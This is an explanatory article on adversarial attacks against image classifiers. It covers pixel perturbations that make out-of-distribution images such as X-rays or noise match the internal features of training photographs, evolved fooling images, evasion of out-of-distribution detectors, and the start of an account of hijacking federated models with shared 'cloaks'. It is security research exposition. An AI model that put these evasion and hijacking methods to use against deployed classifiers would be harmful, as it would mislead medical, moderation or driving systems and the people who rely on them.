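# Out-of-distribution inputs that imitate training data in a model's feature space

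## How a classifier comes to accept an input that has nothing to do with its task

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on labeled pictures, and its accuracy holds only for new pictures that resemble those. An attacker can take a picture unrelated to the classifier's task and alter its pixels until the classifier processes it like ordinary training data.

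In *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020) altered a chest X-ray so that a neural network's internal description of it was almost identical to its description of a photograph of Santa Claus. The network, ResNet-18, was trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, none of which covers X-rays. The changes were limited so that a person would still see an X-ray. The rest of the network receives only the internal description, so it can't distinguish the two pictures.

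### Feature extractor and head

A classifier can be divided into two parts. The feature extractor turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers, its feature vector $z = f(x)$, and the head turns that vector into class probabilities, $p = g(z)$. In ResNet-18, the extractor reduces a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, to 512 numbers.

The head is small. For each class $i$ it computes a score $s_i$, a weighted sum of the features, and then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

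$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Every $p_i$ is positive and they sum to 1, so some known class always gets the highest probability. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) calls this the closed-set nature of such networks, meaning that the head has no output for "none of these". Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a network with three classes gives a strange picture the scores −5, −9 and −9. The first class receives a probability of 96%, even though three low scores might suggest that the picture fits none of the classes.

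The head receives only the feature vector, so two pictures with the same vector get the same probabilities, however different they look. Since the vector's 512 numbers cannot record everything about a picture's 150,528 values, many pictures must share each region of the feature space. Training pushes the extractor to separate the classes it has examples of, but does nothing in particular to keep X-rays away from those classes.

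### Inputs from outside the training distribution

In-distribution inputs come from the same source as the training data. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input: it comes from a different distribution, and its labels do not overlap with those of the training data. The paper's example is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Handwritten digits are OOD for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. A blurred photograph of a truck is not OOD under this definition, because truck is one of the ten classes.

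A classifier's confidence is its largest softmax probability. It should be low on OOD inputs, and to some extent it is. In Sehwag and colleagues' examples for CIFAR-10 models, mean confidence is 0.99 on ordinary test images and 0.53 on unaltered OOD images. After an attack on the OOD images, mean confidence is 1.00 and every image is labeled "cat". Even without an attack, a confidence threshold is a weak filter, since Bendale and Boult found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get uniformly low probabilities.

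Part of the reason is mathematical. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) analyses networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive signals on and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function within each. Far enough out in almost any direction, an input stays inside one region, the gaps between the class scores grow with distance, and softmax pushes the top probability towards 1. But pixels have minimum and maximum values, which limit how far out an image can be. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that this result therefore does not imply arbitrarily high confidence on images. It does make overconfidence on strange images unsurprising, but finding an image that gets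 a particular label takes a search.

### Searching for the right pixels

The standard search is projected gradient descent. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights while the pictures stay fixed. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels move. The attacker writes down a quantity $J(x)$ that should become small, for instance the distance between the picture's features and some desired feature vector, and computes its gradient, which tells for every pixel whether making it brighter raises or lowers $J$. Then the attacker repeats one step many times:

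$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t))\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same small step $\alpha$. Clipping then keeps each pixel within the valid range and within $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget, of its value in the starting picture. With brightness from 0 to 255 and a budget of 10, a pixel that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 90 to 110, and one that starts at 250 can go no higher than 255.

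This version bounds the largest change to any single pixel, the $L_\infty$ norm. An attacker can instead bound the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, which allows a few pixels to change a lot if the others barely change. Liang and colleagues used the $L_2$ norm in all their experiments. Budgets in the two norms are not comparable, even when the numbers are the same.

Gradient descent can get stuck in a poor local solution, so attackers usually start from a slightly randomised copy of the image and may try several starts. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the start matters in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images to raise the classifier's error. The runs ended in different places but at very similar error values. This result is for classification error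 and may not hold for distances between features.

Researchers developed this machinery for a different kind of input, the classic adversarial example. Write $C(x)$ for the class with the highest probability and $y$ for the correct class of an in-distribution picture $x$. A perturbation $\delta$ makes a classic adversarial example if

$$C(x) = y, \qquad C(x + \delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

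Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change that would turn a correctly classified picture into a chosen wrong class, and found one for every sample they tried. In one figure, AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, labels a column of different pictures "ostrich" after changes that averaged 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. This definition requires the input to have a correct class $y$. A chest X-ray has none among ImageNet's thousand classes, so any label is a mistake.

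### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker can see

Some attackers want a deployed model to assign an out-of-distribution (OOD) input to a class they have chosen. Sehwag and colleagues, for example, alter assorted OOD images so that a model confidently classifies them as cats. The attacker can work on each image separately, and a single success may be enough.

Model hijacking requires more than a confident prediction, because the attacker wants the target model to perform the attacker's task instead of the one its owner trained it for. In *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a CIFAR-10 classifier read handwritten digits. The attacker first assigns a CIFAR-10 class to each digit, say airplane to 0 and automobile to 1, then alters the digit images so that the classifier predicts the class assigned to the correct digit. The predictions have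 to be correct across a whole dataset, including images that weren't used to prepare the attack.

Either goal is easier the more of the target model the attacker can inspect. An attacker with full (white-box) access has the weights and can compute exact gradients and feature vectors. An attacker without the weights may compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and count on transfer, which is when a perturbation computed on one model also succeeds on another. Surrogates vary greatly in how closely they match the target. Mądry and colleagues consider an attacker who knows only the rough architecture and the training data. Li and colleagues consider one with much better access, a participant in federated learning, where several parties train a model jointly and receive fresh copies of it during training.

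The most restricted attacker can only send queries and read the probabilities that come back. Sehwag and colleagues assume this level of access for their attack on Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service. The attacker can use queries to estimate gradients of the class probabilities, or to run a search that needs no gradients. But the attacker cannot see $z$, and so cannot directly measure how far a picture's features are from a chosen vector.

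### Unrecognisable images with confident labels

One of the first demonstrations of the acceptance problem needed only the network's output probabilities. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for each class, mutates one of them at random, runs the network on the result, and replaces the current best image of any class for which the mutant scores higher.

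On LeNet, a small network for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, evolved pictures that look like static reached 99.99% confidence for every digit in fewer than 50 generations. Pixel-by-pixel mutation worked less well on AlexNet, where the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had a picture at 99% or more. Nguyen and colleagues then evolved small formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which produces regular patterns. Median confidence rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent on the pixels, which unlike evolution needs access to the network's internals, also reached 99.99%.

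Many of the patterned pictures contain features of the class the network assigns them, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Often a feature repeats across the picture, and when the experimenters deleted some of the copies, the network's confidence tended to drop slightly. They concluded that the networks rely more on small and middle-sized features than on overall shape. Their broader explanation is that a classifier learns only the probability of a label given a picture. It divides the space of possible pictures among its classes, so each class's region is far larger than the part its training pictures occupy, and a picture deep inside that region gets high confidence even if it looks like nothing in the training set. A model that also learned how probable the picture itself is could in principle lower its confidence in such pictures, but the experimenters had no such model for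 ImageNet-sized pictures to test this on.

Retraining gave mixed results. The experimenters added a class for fooling images, trained a new network, and evolved new images against it. For MNIST, 15 rounds of this made no difference. For ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pattern pictures into the fooling class, so it had learned to detect the style of picture. A decade later, *SPOOF* (2025) repeats the evolutionary attacks on modern networks and finds that the vision transformer ViT-B/16 is the easiest to fool, taking far fewer queries than convolutional networks. Retraining with a fooling class again gives only partial resistance.

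Bendale and Boult noticed that evolving these images raises the score of one class without adjusting the others, whereas a real photograph of a hammerhead shark also scores high for other sharks. A check on the full pattern of scores can therefore catch many of the evolved images. They argued that an attacker would also have to get the relative scores of the other 999 classes right to pass such a check.

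### Matching one image's features to another's

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, had a method that does so as a by-product. They took a source image $I_s$ and a guide image $I_g$ from another class, and looked for a picture close to the source whose activations $\varphi_k$ at layer $k$ of the network match those of the guide:

$$\min_I \; \|\varphi_k(I) - \varphi_k(I_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta$$

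This formula doesn't use the class label. With $\delta$ at 10 out of 255, the changes are hard to see. For 100 random pairs on CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, the network never gave the altered image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. When the method targets the last layer before the class scores, all thousand scores approach the guide's, because the network computes them from that layer alone.

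A larger budget for altering the source image brings it much closer to the guide in feature space. At a layer with 4,096 features, a budget of 5 reduced the distance between the two to 32% of its original value, a budget of 10 to 12%, and a budget of 25 to 5%. The altered images also lie among real data. In 71 of 100 pairs on CaffeNet, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in feature space, and two statistical tests placed the altered image among the guide's natural neighbours. Adversarial images made with the method of Szegedy and colleagues, which targets only the label, fitted in less well.

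One explanation of classic adversarial examples is that networks behave too much like linear functions. Sabour and colleagues tested whether this also explained their results by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the source, but the distance never fell below 80% of the original. An untrained network with random orthonormal weights, however, reached the same 12% at a budget of 10, which suggests that the architecture is at least one factor.

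The method has limits for an attacker. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the images made on one network, but they usually did not assign the guide's label, so an attacker can cause an error on another network much more reliably than a chosen label. The method also did not always work on low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters, and in some of those cases it needed a perturbation large enough to leave visible traces of the guide. Li and colleagues later fed images of this kind, digits, to a hijacked classifier.

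*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) still applies the same objective, using it on pre-trained feature extractors on which other people build their own heads, since a match in the features carries over to any head that follows. Sabour and colleagues paired natural photographs, nearly all from ImageNet. Their formula does not require the source to be a natural photograph, and Liang and colleagues used the X-ray as the source instead.

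## Moving a foreign image onto the features of a training image

The X-ray attack of Liang and colleagues minimises the same squared distance between feature vectors as the method of Sabour and colleagues, but it starts from an image that belongs to none of the target model's classes. If the altered image's features match those of the training image, the model's head gives the same output for both, and any OOD detector that uses only the features gives them the same score.

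### The algorithm

The attacker needs the target model's feature extractor $f$, an in-distribution image $x_{in}$ whose features the attack tries to match, an OOD image $x'_{out}$ to start from, and a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. The search has five steps.

1. Draw random noise $\xi$ no larger than the budget and start from $x_0 = x'_{out} + \xi$.
2. Measure how far the current picture's features are from the goal: $J(x) = \|f(x) - f(x_{in})\|_2^2$.
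3. Compute the gradient of $J$ with respect to every pixel value and take a small step that lowers $J$.
4. Clip the result, so that it stays within $\varepsilon$ of $x'_{out}$ and every pixel keeps a valid brightness.
5. Go back to step 2 and repeat, up to a fixed number of times.

This is projected gradient descent, except that for the $L_2$ budgets in these experiments, each step follows the gradient divided by its length rather than the gradient's sign, so the pixels with the strongest influence on the features move most. In their main tests, Liang and colleagues set the step size to a hundredth of the budget and ran 10,000 steps with Adamax, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step for each pixel.

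Clipping keeps the picture foreign by preventing the search from redrawing the X-ray as the photograph, which would also match the features. The algorithm computes a new perturbation for each pair of pictures, whereas a cloak is a single perturbation that a hijacker applies to every input of a class.

### Results on ImageNet networks

Liang and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes as target images. They started from three OOD pictures: a chest X-ray, a CT slice of a lung and an image of random noise. They made 1,000 altered versions of each, one per target, first for ResNet-18 and then for DenseNet-121, a network with 1,024 features.

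The experimenters measured the remaining error as the average absolute difference between the two feature vectors, divided by the largest absolute value in the goal vector. On both networks, the error was below 0.1% in most runs. If the largest feature is 5, that is an average difference of less than 0.005. The error is larger relative to a typical feature, because the measure divides by the largest one. In most cases, the experimenters could make a single X-ray take on the features of whichever photograph they chose.

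They then tried the simplest OOD detector, a threshold on the classifier's confidence. AUROC, which measures a detector's performance across all thresholds, is the chance that it ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For pictures made from noise, AUROC was 0.500 on both ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. For those made from the X-ray, it was 0.643 and 0.638 respectively, and for those made from the CT slice, it was 0.633 and 0.651.

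An AUROC of 0.64 is poor for a detector but better than guessing, so the altered medical pictures were still slightly distinguishable from in-distribution images. One possible reason is that they were allowed to change less. Liang and colleagues allowed the X-ray and the CT slice an $L_2$ change of 5, and the noise image a change of 20 on ResNet-18 and 30 on DenseNet-121. Because they varied the starting picture and this limit together, the results don't show how much each one mattered. They also give no AUROC for the unaltered pictures, so it is unclear how well the detector would have done without the attack.

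An $L_2$ budget covers the whole image, so the change it allows per pixel value depends on how many values the image has. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the example scale in the algorithm, an $L_2$ change of 5 spread evenly over 150,528 values is $5/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.013$ per value, or about 3 of 255 brightness levels. The table shows this conversion for the main tests.

| Target model | Starting picture | $L_2$ budget | Evenly spread change, in levels of 255 |
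|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, ImageNet | X-ray, CT slice | 5 | 3 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | noise | 20 | 13 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | noise | 30 | 20 |
| ResNet-18, retinal scans | photograph of a retina | 10 | 7 |
| ResNet-18, retinal scans | noise | 20 | 13 |
| ResNet-18, lung CT | X-ray, noise | 20 | 13 |
| Traffic-sign network | noise | 10 | 46 |

A change of 3 levels is hard to see on an X-ray. A change of 46 levels is easy to see on most images, but a noise image still looks like noise afterwards. Liang and colleagues inspected the images they had made from noise for the ImageNet networks and found them unrecognisable.

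### Medical scans and traffic signs

A classifier of everyday objects is unlikely to receive an X-ray. Three further tests use narrower tasks for which classifiers are deployed, and in two of them the classifier might plausibly receive the foreign image.

One target model, a ResNet-18, sorts optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section, into four classes. Liang and colleagues trained it on 4,000 scans and reached more than 95% accuracy. They chose a greyscale photograph of a retina taken from the front as the foreign image, because a clinic may need both kinds of image for a diagnosis. The search altered this photograph to match the features of each of the 968 test scans, and did the same with a noise image.

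A second ResNet-18 separates lung CT slices of patients with COVID-19 from those of patients without it, again with more than 95% accuracy. Starting from a chest X-ray and from noise, the search matched the features of 400 test slices, mostly with an error under 0.1%. Some of the noise images therefore have nearly the same feature vector as a slice with ground-glass opacity, the hazy pattern that infected lungs show, though they contain no lung.

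The third target model recognises traffic signs in 32 by 32 pixel pictures with over 99% accuracy, using only 128 features. The experimenters made a noise image for each of the 12,630 test pictures, and most errors were again below 0.1%. They suggest that drivers should switch off vision-based autopilots until someone solves the problem. The experiment is too narrow to support that advice, because the attack set pixel values directly and used the network's gradients, which an attacker holding a printed sign in front of a car can't easily do.

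### Likelihoods and other detection scores

These networks all compress the picture, but the generative model Glow keeps all of its information. Glow uses reversible steps to turn the picture into a vector with as many numbers as the picture has, and from that vector it computes how likely the picture is under the distribution of the training data. Because no information is lost, this likelihood might seem harder to fake.

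Liang and colleagues trained Glow on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, and ran their algorithm with the negative log-likelihood in place of the feature vector. Starting from a coloured spiral with a negative log-likelihood of 3.53, they made spirals that matched the scores of 160 face photographs. The spirals and the photographs had almost identical score distributions. A refined score, which subtracts a measure of how well the picture compresses as a PNG file, was no better at separating them, with an AUROC of 0.500, equivalent to chance.

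They attribute this to gaps in Glow's vector space. There are far too few training pictures to fill it, so a foreign picture can sit in an empty spot that happens to have the right likelihood. A simpler reason is that, although Glow's reversible steps preserve the whole picture, the detector uses only the final score, which reduces the picture to one number. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values that can be changed to adjust that number.

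Liang and colleagues attacked nine detection methods, and most of the AUROC values were at or near 0.5. Depending on the detector, they matched the feature vector, the class scores or the detection score itself, and matching one number is a much weaker result than matching 512. In a few cases AUROC fell far below 0.5, as low as 0.179, meaning the detector ranked the altered pictures as more ordinary than real test pictures. These tests mostly used CIFAR-10 and similar small pictures with a budget of 10, or about 46 brightness levels per value.

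Two methods resisted the attack to some degree. One was an energy-based classifier, which also learns to assign a score to whole pictures. When the attack started from noise, the result often resembled a CIFAR-10 picture and so was arguably no longer OOD. The attack worked when the experimenters started from a coloured spiral instead. It failed against the other method, Certified Certain Uncertainty, which estimates how densely training pictures fill the space of pixels, without compressing them first. Liang and colleagues doubt that such density estimates will work on large images.

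### Why reconstruction may expose the attack

An autoencoder compresses a picture to a vector $z$ and rebuilds the picture from $z$. An autoencoder trained only on in-distribution pictures should rebuild those well and others badly, so a detector can use the reconstruction error as its score.

Liang and colleagues argue that their attack would fail against this detector. If the altered X-ray has the same vector as a photograph of Santa Claus, the decoder reconstructs the photograph, because it receives only that vector. The detector then compares the X-ray with the reconstructed photograph and finds a large error. In symbols, $z_{out} = z_{in}$ implies $\hat{x}_{out} = \hat{x}_{in}$, and the score becomes $\|x_{out} - \hat{x}_{in}\|$.

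They did not test this, but an older experiment supports the middle step. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, reports that Sabour and colleagues converted the internal activations of their altered pictures back into images, which resembled the guide rather than the source.

The argument holds if the attacker matches the autoencoder's own vector. To pass the check as well, the altered picture would have to look like the reconstruction, and so like the photograph. The attacker's task is easier if the autoencoder is separate from the classifier, because the altered X-ray then only has to match the classifier's features while the autoencoder rebuilds it as an X-ray. Liang and colleagues name good reconstruction of OOD pictures as a known weakness of the method. A second weakness they name is that pixel distance measures likeness badly, since a scan of a heart and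 a slightly deformed reconstruction of it can be far apart.

### Counting pictures and vectors

The experiments show that matches exist for these networks and pictures. Liang and colleagues explain them by compression, and begin with a count.

A picture has 150,528 values with 256 levels each, so there are $256^{150{,}528} = 2^{1{,}204{,}224}$ possible pictures. ResNet-18's 512 features are 32-bit floating-point numbers, which allow about $2^{32 \cdot 512} = 2^{16{,}384}$ different vectors. By the pigeonhole principle, some pictures must share a vector. On average, about $2^{1{,}187{,}840}$ pictures map to each vector.

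The counting argument proves that collisions exist, but not that an X-ray collides with a photograph. An extractor could give every ImageNet photograph its own vector and map all other pictures to one further vector. Nearly all pictures would then collide, as the argument requires, yet no foreign picture would share its features with an ImageNet photograph. Liang and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by assuming that each OOD picture is mapped to a vector at random, with all vectors equally likely. OOD pictures then almost certainly cover every possible vector. They present this as a worst case, and there is no reason to expect a trained network to map pictures this way.

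The count also doesn't show how much an image must change to match another image's features. Suppose an attacker may change each value of an X-ray by at most one brightness level. If no value is at either end of the scale, each has three options, which makes $3^{150{,}528}$ or about $2^{238{,}600}$ pictures. That is still far more than the number of vectors, so some of these practically identical X-rays must share a vector. But they could share vectors only with each other, and none with a photograph. To explain how a small change can produce a match with a photograph, we have to look at how the features respond when pixels change.

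### The linear case

A linear extractor shows this in miniature. It multiplies the picture by a matrix, $z = Wx$. If $W$ has fewer rows than columns, there are directions $\eta$ with $W\eta = 0$. Together they form the null space of $W$, and moving a picture along any of them leaves the features unchanged. Take pictures with three values and an extractor with two features:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad x_{in} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad x_{out} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

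The training picture has features $(1, 1)$ and the foreign picture has $(2, 2)$. The attacker has to lower both features by 1. Many changes do this, and when the rows of $W$ are independent, as here, the shortest is

$$\delta = W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} (W x_{in} - W x_{out}) = \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, -\tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

The change to the foreign picture has length 0.82, although the foreign and training pictures are 2.45 apart. The aligned picture is $(-\tfrac{1}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{4}{3})$, and its features are $(1, 1)$. It still differs from the training picture by $\tfrac{4}{3}$ in each value, but this difference lies along $(1, 1, -1)$, the only direction that $W$ maps to zero.

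The attacker therefore has to remove only the part of the difference that affects the extractor's features, which here is a third of the distance. In a linear extractor from 150,528 values to 512 features, only $\sqrt{512/150{,}528}$, or about 6%, of the length of a difference in a random direction would affect the features. The share should be larger in a trained extractor, because training makes it respond to the ways pictures differ.

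The limits on pixel values make the required change larger. If no value may be negative, the aligned picture above is not allowed, and the nearest valid one is $(0, 0, 1)$, which takes a change of length 1.

Liang and colleagues describe the same situation starting from a training picture. They add null-space directions to it, in any amount, until it looks like garbage, while its features stay the same. In the example, subtracting $\tfrac{4}{3}$ of $(1, 1, -1)$ from the training picture gives the same picture that the attacker reached from the foreign one.

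### From one matrix to a network

A network is not linear, but near any given picture it behaves approximately as if it were:

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + J_x\,\delta$$

The Jacobian $J_x$ records how much each feature changes per unit change in each pixel value. For ResNet-18 it has 512 rows and 150,528 columns, so at least 150,016 independent directions leave the features unchanged to a first approximation. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) describes large pre-trained models this way. It separates the null space of such directions around an image from the directions perpendicular to it, along which small pixel changes can move the features a long way.

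How far the features move depends on the Jacobian's singular values. Each singular value $\sigma_i$ belongs to one direction in pixel space and one in feature space, and gives the factor by which the network stretches a small change along that direction. If the features have to move by $r_i$ along the $i$-th feature direction, the shortest change in the pixels satisfies

$$\|\delta\|^2 = \sum_i \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

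Moving the features by 10 in a direction with singular value 4 requires a pixel change of 2.5. With a singular value of 0.1, it requires a change of 100, and the picture would probably no longer look like an X-ray. Matching the features with a small pixel change therefore requires a large null space, so that the visible difference between the pictures can remain, and large singular values in the directions where the features have to move. Compression guarantees the large null space, but the size of the singular values depends on the trained network.

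Salman and colleagues computed the singular values for CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared vector space, and found that they agreed with direct measurements of how quickly its output changes along each direction. They then minimised the same squared distance as Liang and colleagues to bring images to the vectors of quite different images. The changes were so small that they multiplied them by 50 to make them visible in print. An unmodified version of ImageBind, a related model that also handles other kinds of data, put the altered images in the same class as their targets. The result extends the explanation to transformers, but it does not test foreign images because the illustrated pairs are ordinary ImageNet photographs.

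One Jacobian is rarely enough to move the image all the way to the target features. Salman and colleagues attribute the success of their search to the transformer being nearly linear over fairly large regions, but Sabour and colleagues found that a single linear approximation fell far short of the full search. The algorithm of Liang and colleagues avoids the problem by computing a new gradient at every step. That gradient is proportional to $J_x^\top (f(x) - z_{in})$, so it always points along directions to which the features currently respond.

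### What a trained network ignores

Any feature extractor that compresses its input has to discard some information, and training influences which information it discards. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argue in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that ordinary training makes classifiers discard too much, including information that matters for the deployed task.

Their central notion is the pre-image, the set of all inputs that produce the same output at a given layer. If $x$ and $x^*$ lie in the same pre-image but a human would put them in different classes, Jacobsen and colleagues call $x^*$ an invariance-based adversarial example. They point out that, with no limit on the size of the change, $x^*$ is also an ordinary adversarial example measured from a different starting point. The altered X-ray fits this description, except that it has no correct class. A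 tiny change to the original X-ray moved its features a long way, so the network is too sensitive. It is also too invariant, because the altered X-ray has the same features as the photograph of Santa Claus despite the huge difference between the two images.

To study the second failure, they built a classifier that loses no information. It converts a picture into a vector of equal size, uses the first entries as class scores and leaves the rest unused. Because every step is reversible, they could combine the class scores of one picture with the unused entries of another and compute the picture that produces the combined vector. On ImageNet the network was about as accurate as ResNet-18, with an error of 29.5% compared with 30.4%.

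The combined pictures looked like the picture that had supplied the unused entries. All 1,000 class scores came from the other picture, but they hardly affected what a person would see. To show that this was not specific to reversible networks, Jacobsen and colleagues also attacked a standard ResNet-152. They used 3,000 steps of gradient descent to minimise the squared difference between the class scores of two pictures, with no limit on how much a picture could change, and again got pictures with different content and almost the same scores.

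Their explanation is the training objective. Cross-entropy, the standard objective for classifiers, rewards class scores that predict the label. Once some features predict it well, using the others earns no further reward. In a toy task that illustrates this, a classifier must tell which of two spheres a point with 100 coordinates lies on. The spheres share a centre and have radii 1 and 10. A classifier that ignores the last coordinate when computing the distance from the centre can still reach perfect accuracy on test data. But an attacker can move any point from the inner to the outer sphere by changing only that coordinate, which leaves the classifier's output unchanged.

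The information a classifier discards can identify the class just as well as the information it uses. On MNIST digits, the reversible network's class scores had a test error of 0.39%. When the researchers trained a second classifier on the unused entries alone, its error was 0.34%. They then changed the objective to penalise label information in the unused entries. The second classifier's error rose to 27.7%, while the error of the class scores was 0.38%. Exchanging unused entries now changed a digit's style but no longer its identity.

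In a further test, Jacobsen and colleagues added one pixel to each training digit, in a position that revealed the digit's class, and left it out of the test images. The reversible network's error rose from zero in training to 57% in testing with cross-entropy, and to 35% with the new objective. The new objective is therefore only a partial remedy, and it concerns information about the deployed task's own labels. A chest X-ray has no such label, and they did not test whether the new objective makes foreign images harder to align.

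Research on perception gives a sense of how much images with nearly the same features can differ. A model metamer is an input that differs from a reference picture but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments in which Feather and colleagues (2023) made metamers for more than a dozen vision networks and asked people to sort them into 16 classes. Metamers from early layers were still fairly recognisable, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people sorted them little better than chance. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from pictures altered to fool it, helped more than any other remedy they tried, but did not close the gap between human and network recognition.

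Some of what a network ignores seems to be specific to that network. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) started from nearly uniform grey and altered it, with practically no limit on the change, to match a reference image's late-layer activations in several networks in turn. Metamers for a single network remained unrecognisable, but those for a group of convolutional networks became recognisable, as judged by whether classifiers gave them the same label as the reference. Metamers for groups of adversarially trained networks looked almost like reconstructions of the reference. Each added network rules out some of the strange images that would match the reference in the other networks.

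Even several networks together are not a reliable defense. Liang and colleagues attacked six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at once and matched the class scores of all six with images that still looked like noise. But matching ten scores from each classifier means matching only 60 numbers, which is a much looser condition than matching whole layers of activations.

### When all the training pictures are of one kind

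When a classifier is trained only on lung scans, the fact that an image is a lung scan doesn't help it choose between its classes. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that training on one kind of image therefore removes the information that would reveal a foreign one.

They treat a picture as two independent parts. The class features $x_y$ determine the label $y$, and the domain features $x_d$ determine what kind of picture it is. Their theorem uses mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero if the two are independent. It makes three assumptions:

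- All training pictures come from a single domain.
- The feature vector $z$ keeps everything in the picture that helps to predict the label.
- Training finds a $z$ that minimises $I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$, which rewards information about the label and penalises all other information about the picture.

It follows that $I(x_d; z) = 0$, so the features contain no information about the domain. In the proof, every $z$ that meets the second assumption is equally informative about the label, so the objective selects the most compact one. Information about the domain would make $z$ less compact without helping to predict the label, so the most compact $z$ contains none.

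Real training does not minimise this objective exactly, and Yang and colleagues accept that compression may be incomplete. For that case they use Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate based on how much information the features carry. If half of the inputs are foreign and the features carry 0.1 bits about whether an input is foreign, any detector that uses only those features must be wrong at least 32% of the time.

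Another limitation is that the theorem only describes how $z$ varies across the training distribution. A network could ignore all the variation in domain features among lung scans and still respond to a picture far outside that range, because training did not determine its behaviour there.

Yang and colleagues used 11 datasets that each contain one kind of picture, such as satellite images, leaf diseases or tissue samples. They report the share of foreign inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. For a ResNet-50 trained to classify slides of colon tissue, the softmax detector accepted an average of 53% of unaltered foreign pictures across eight datasets. The share was 3% for chest X-rays, 38% for handwritten digits and 96% for photographs of textures.

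Another detector instead compared each picture with its nearest neighbours in the training data, using features from DINOv2, a model pre-trained on a wide variety of images. It accepted 0.0%. Across ten of the datasets, it accepted an average of 0.9% of pictures from other domains. But it accepted 80% of pictures from the same domain that belonged to classes missing from the training data, so Yang and colleagues use it only as a first filter, before a detector that works on the classifier's own features.

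The results suggest a partial rather than complete loss of domain information. A nearest-neighbour detector using the colon classifier's own features accepted 13% of foreign pictures, while the softmax detector accepted 53%. If those features contained nothing about the domain, no detector could have separated the pictures that well. Yang and colleagues say that they did not measure mutual information directly. Poor separation would not prove that the information is missing, because the detector may only be using it badly.

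Feature alignment does not depend on this collapse either. Yang and colleagues count ImageNet as a multi-domain dataset, to which the theorem does not apply, but Liang and colleagues matched features on ImageNet networks as closely as on the lung-scan and traffic-sign classifiers. Where domain information is weak, a foreign image may start closer to the training data in feature space and need a smaller change. Neither team measured how the size of the required change depends on the variety of the training images.

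## Making the model perform the attacker's task

In the X-ray attack, Liang and colleagues chose which photograph each X-ray should match. An attacker who wants a model to read digits can't do this, because aligning a new digit image with the right class would require knowing which digit it shows, and the attacker would then not need the model.

HijackFL, the attack Li and colleagues developed, gets around this with shared perturbations called cloaks. The attacker makes each cloak from labeled images of one digit and can then add it to any image. To classify a new image, the attacker tries each cloak in turn and infers the digit from the model's responses.

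The attack leaves the target model's weights unchanged. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021) had earlier hijacked models by adding images from their own task to the training data (*Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*). That approach works poorly in federated learning, where many parties keep updating the same weights.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, participants train a joint model without sharing their data with each other. In each round, a server sends the current version, called the global model, to some of the participants, called clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data and returns the change in the weights, and the server combines these changes into a new global model. Applications include next-word prediction on Android phones, speech recognition for Siri and models trained on the medical records of several hospitals (Daly, Xiao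 and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*).

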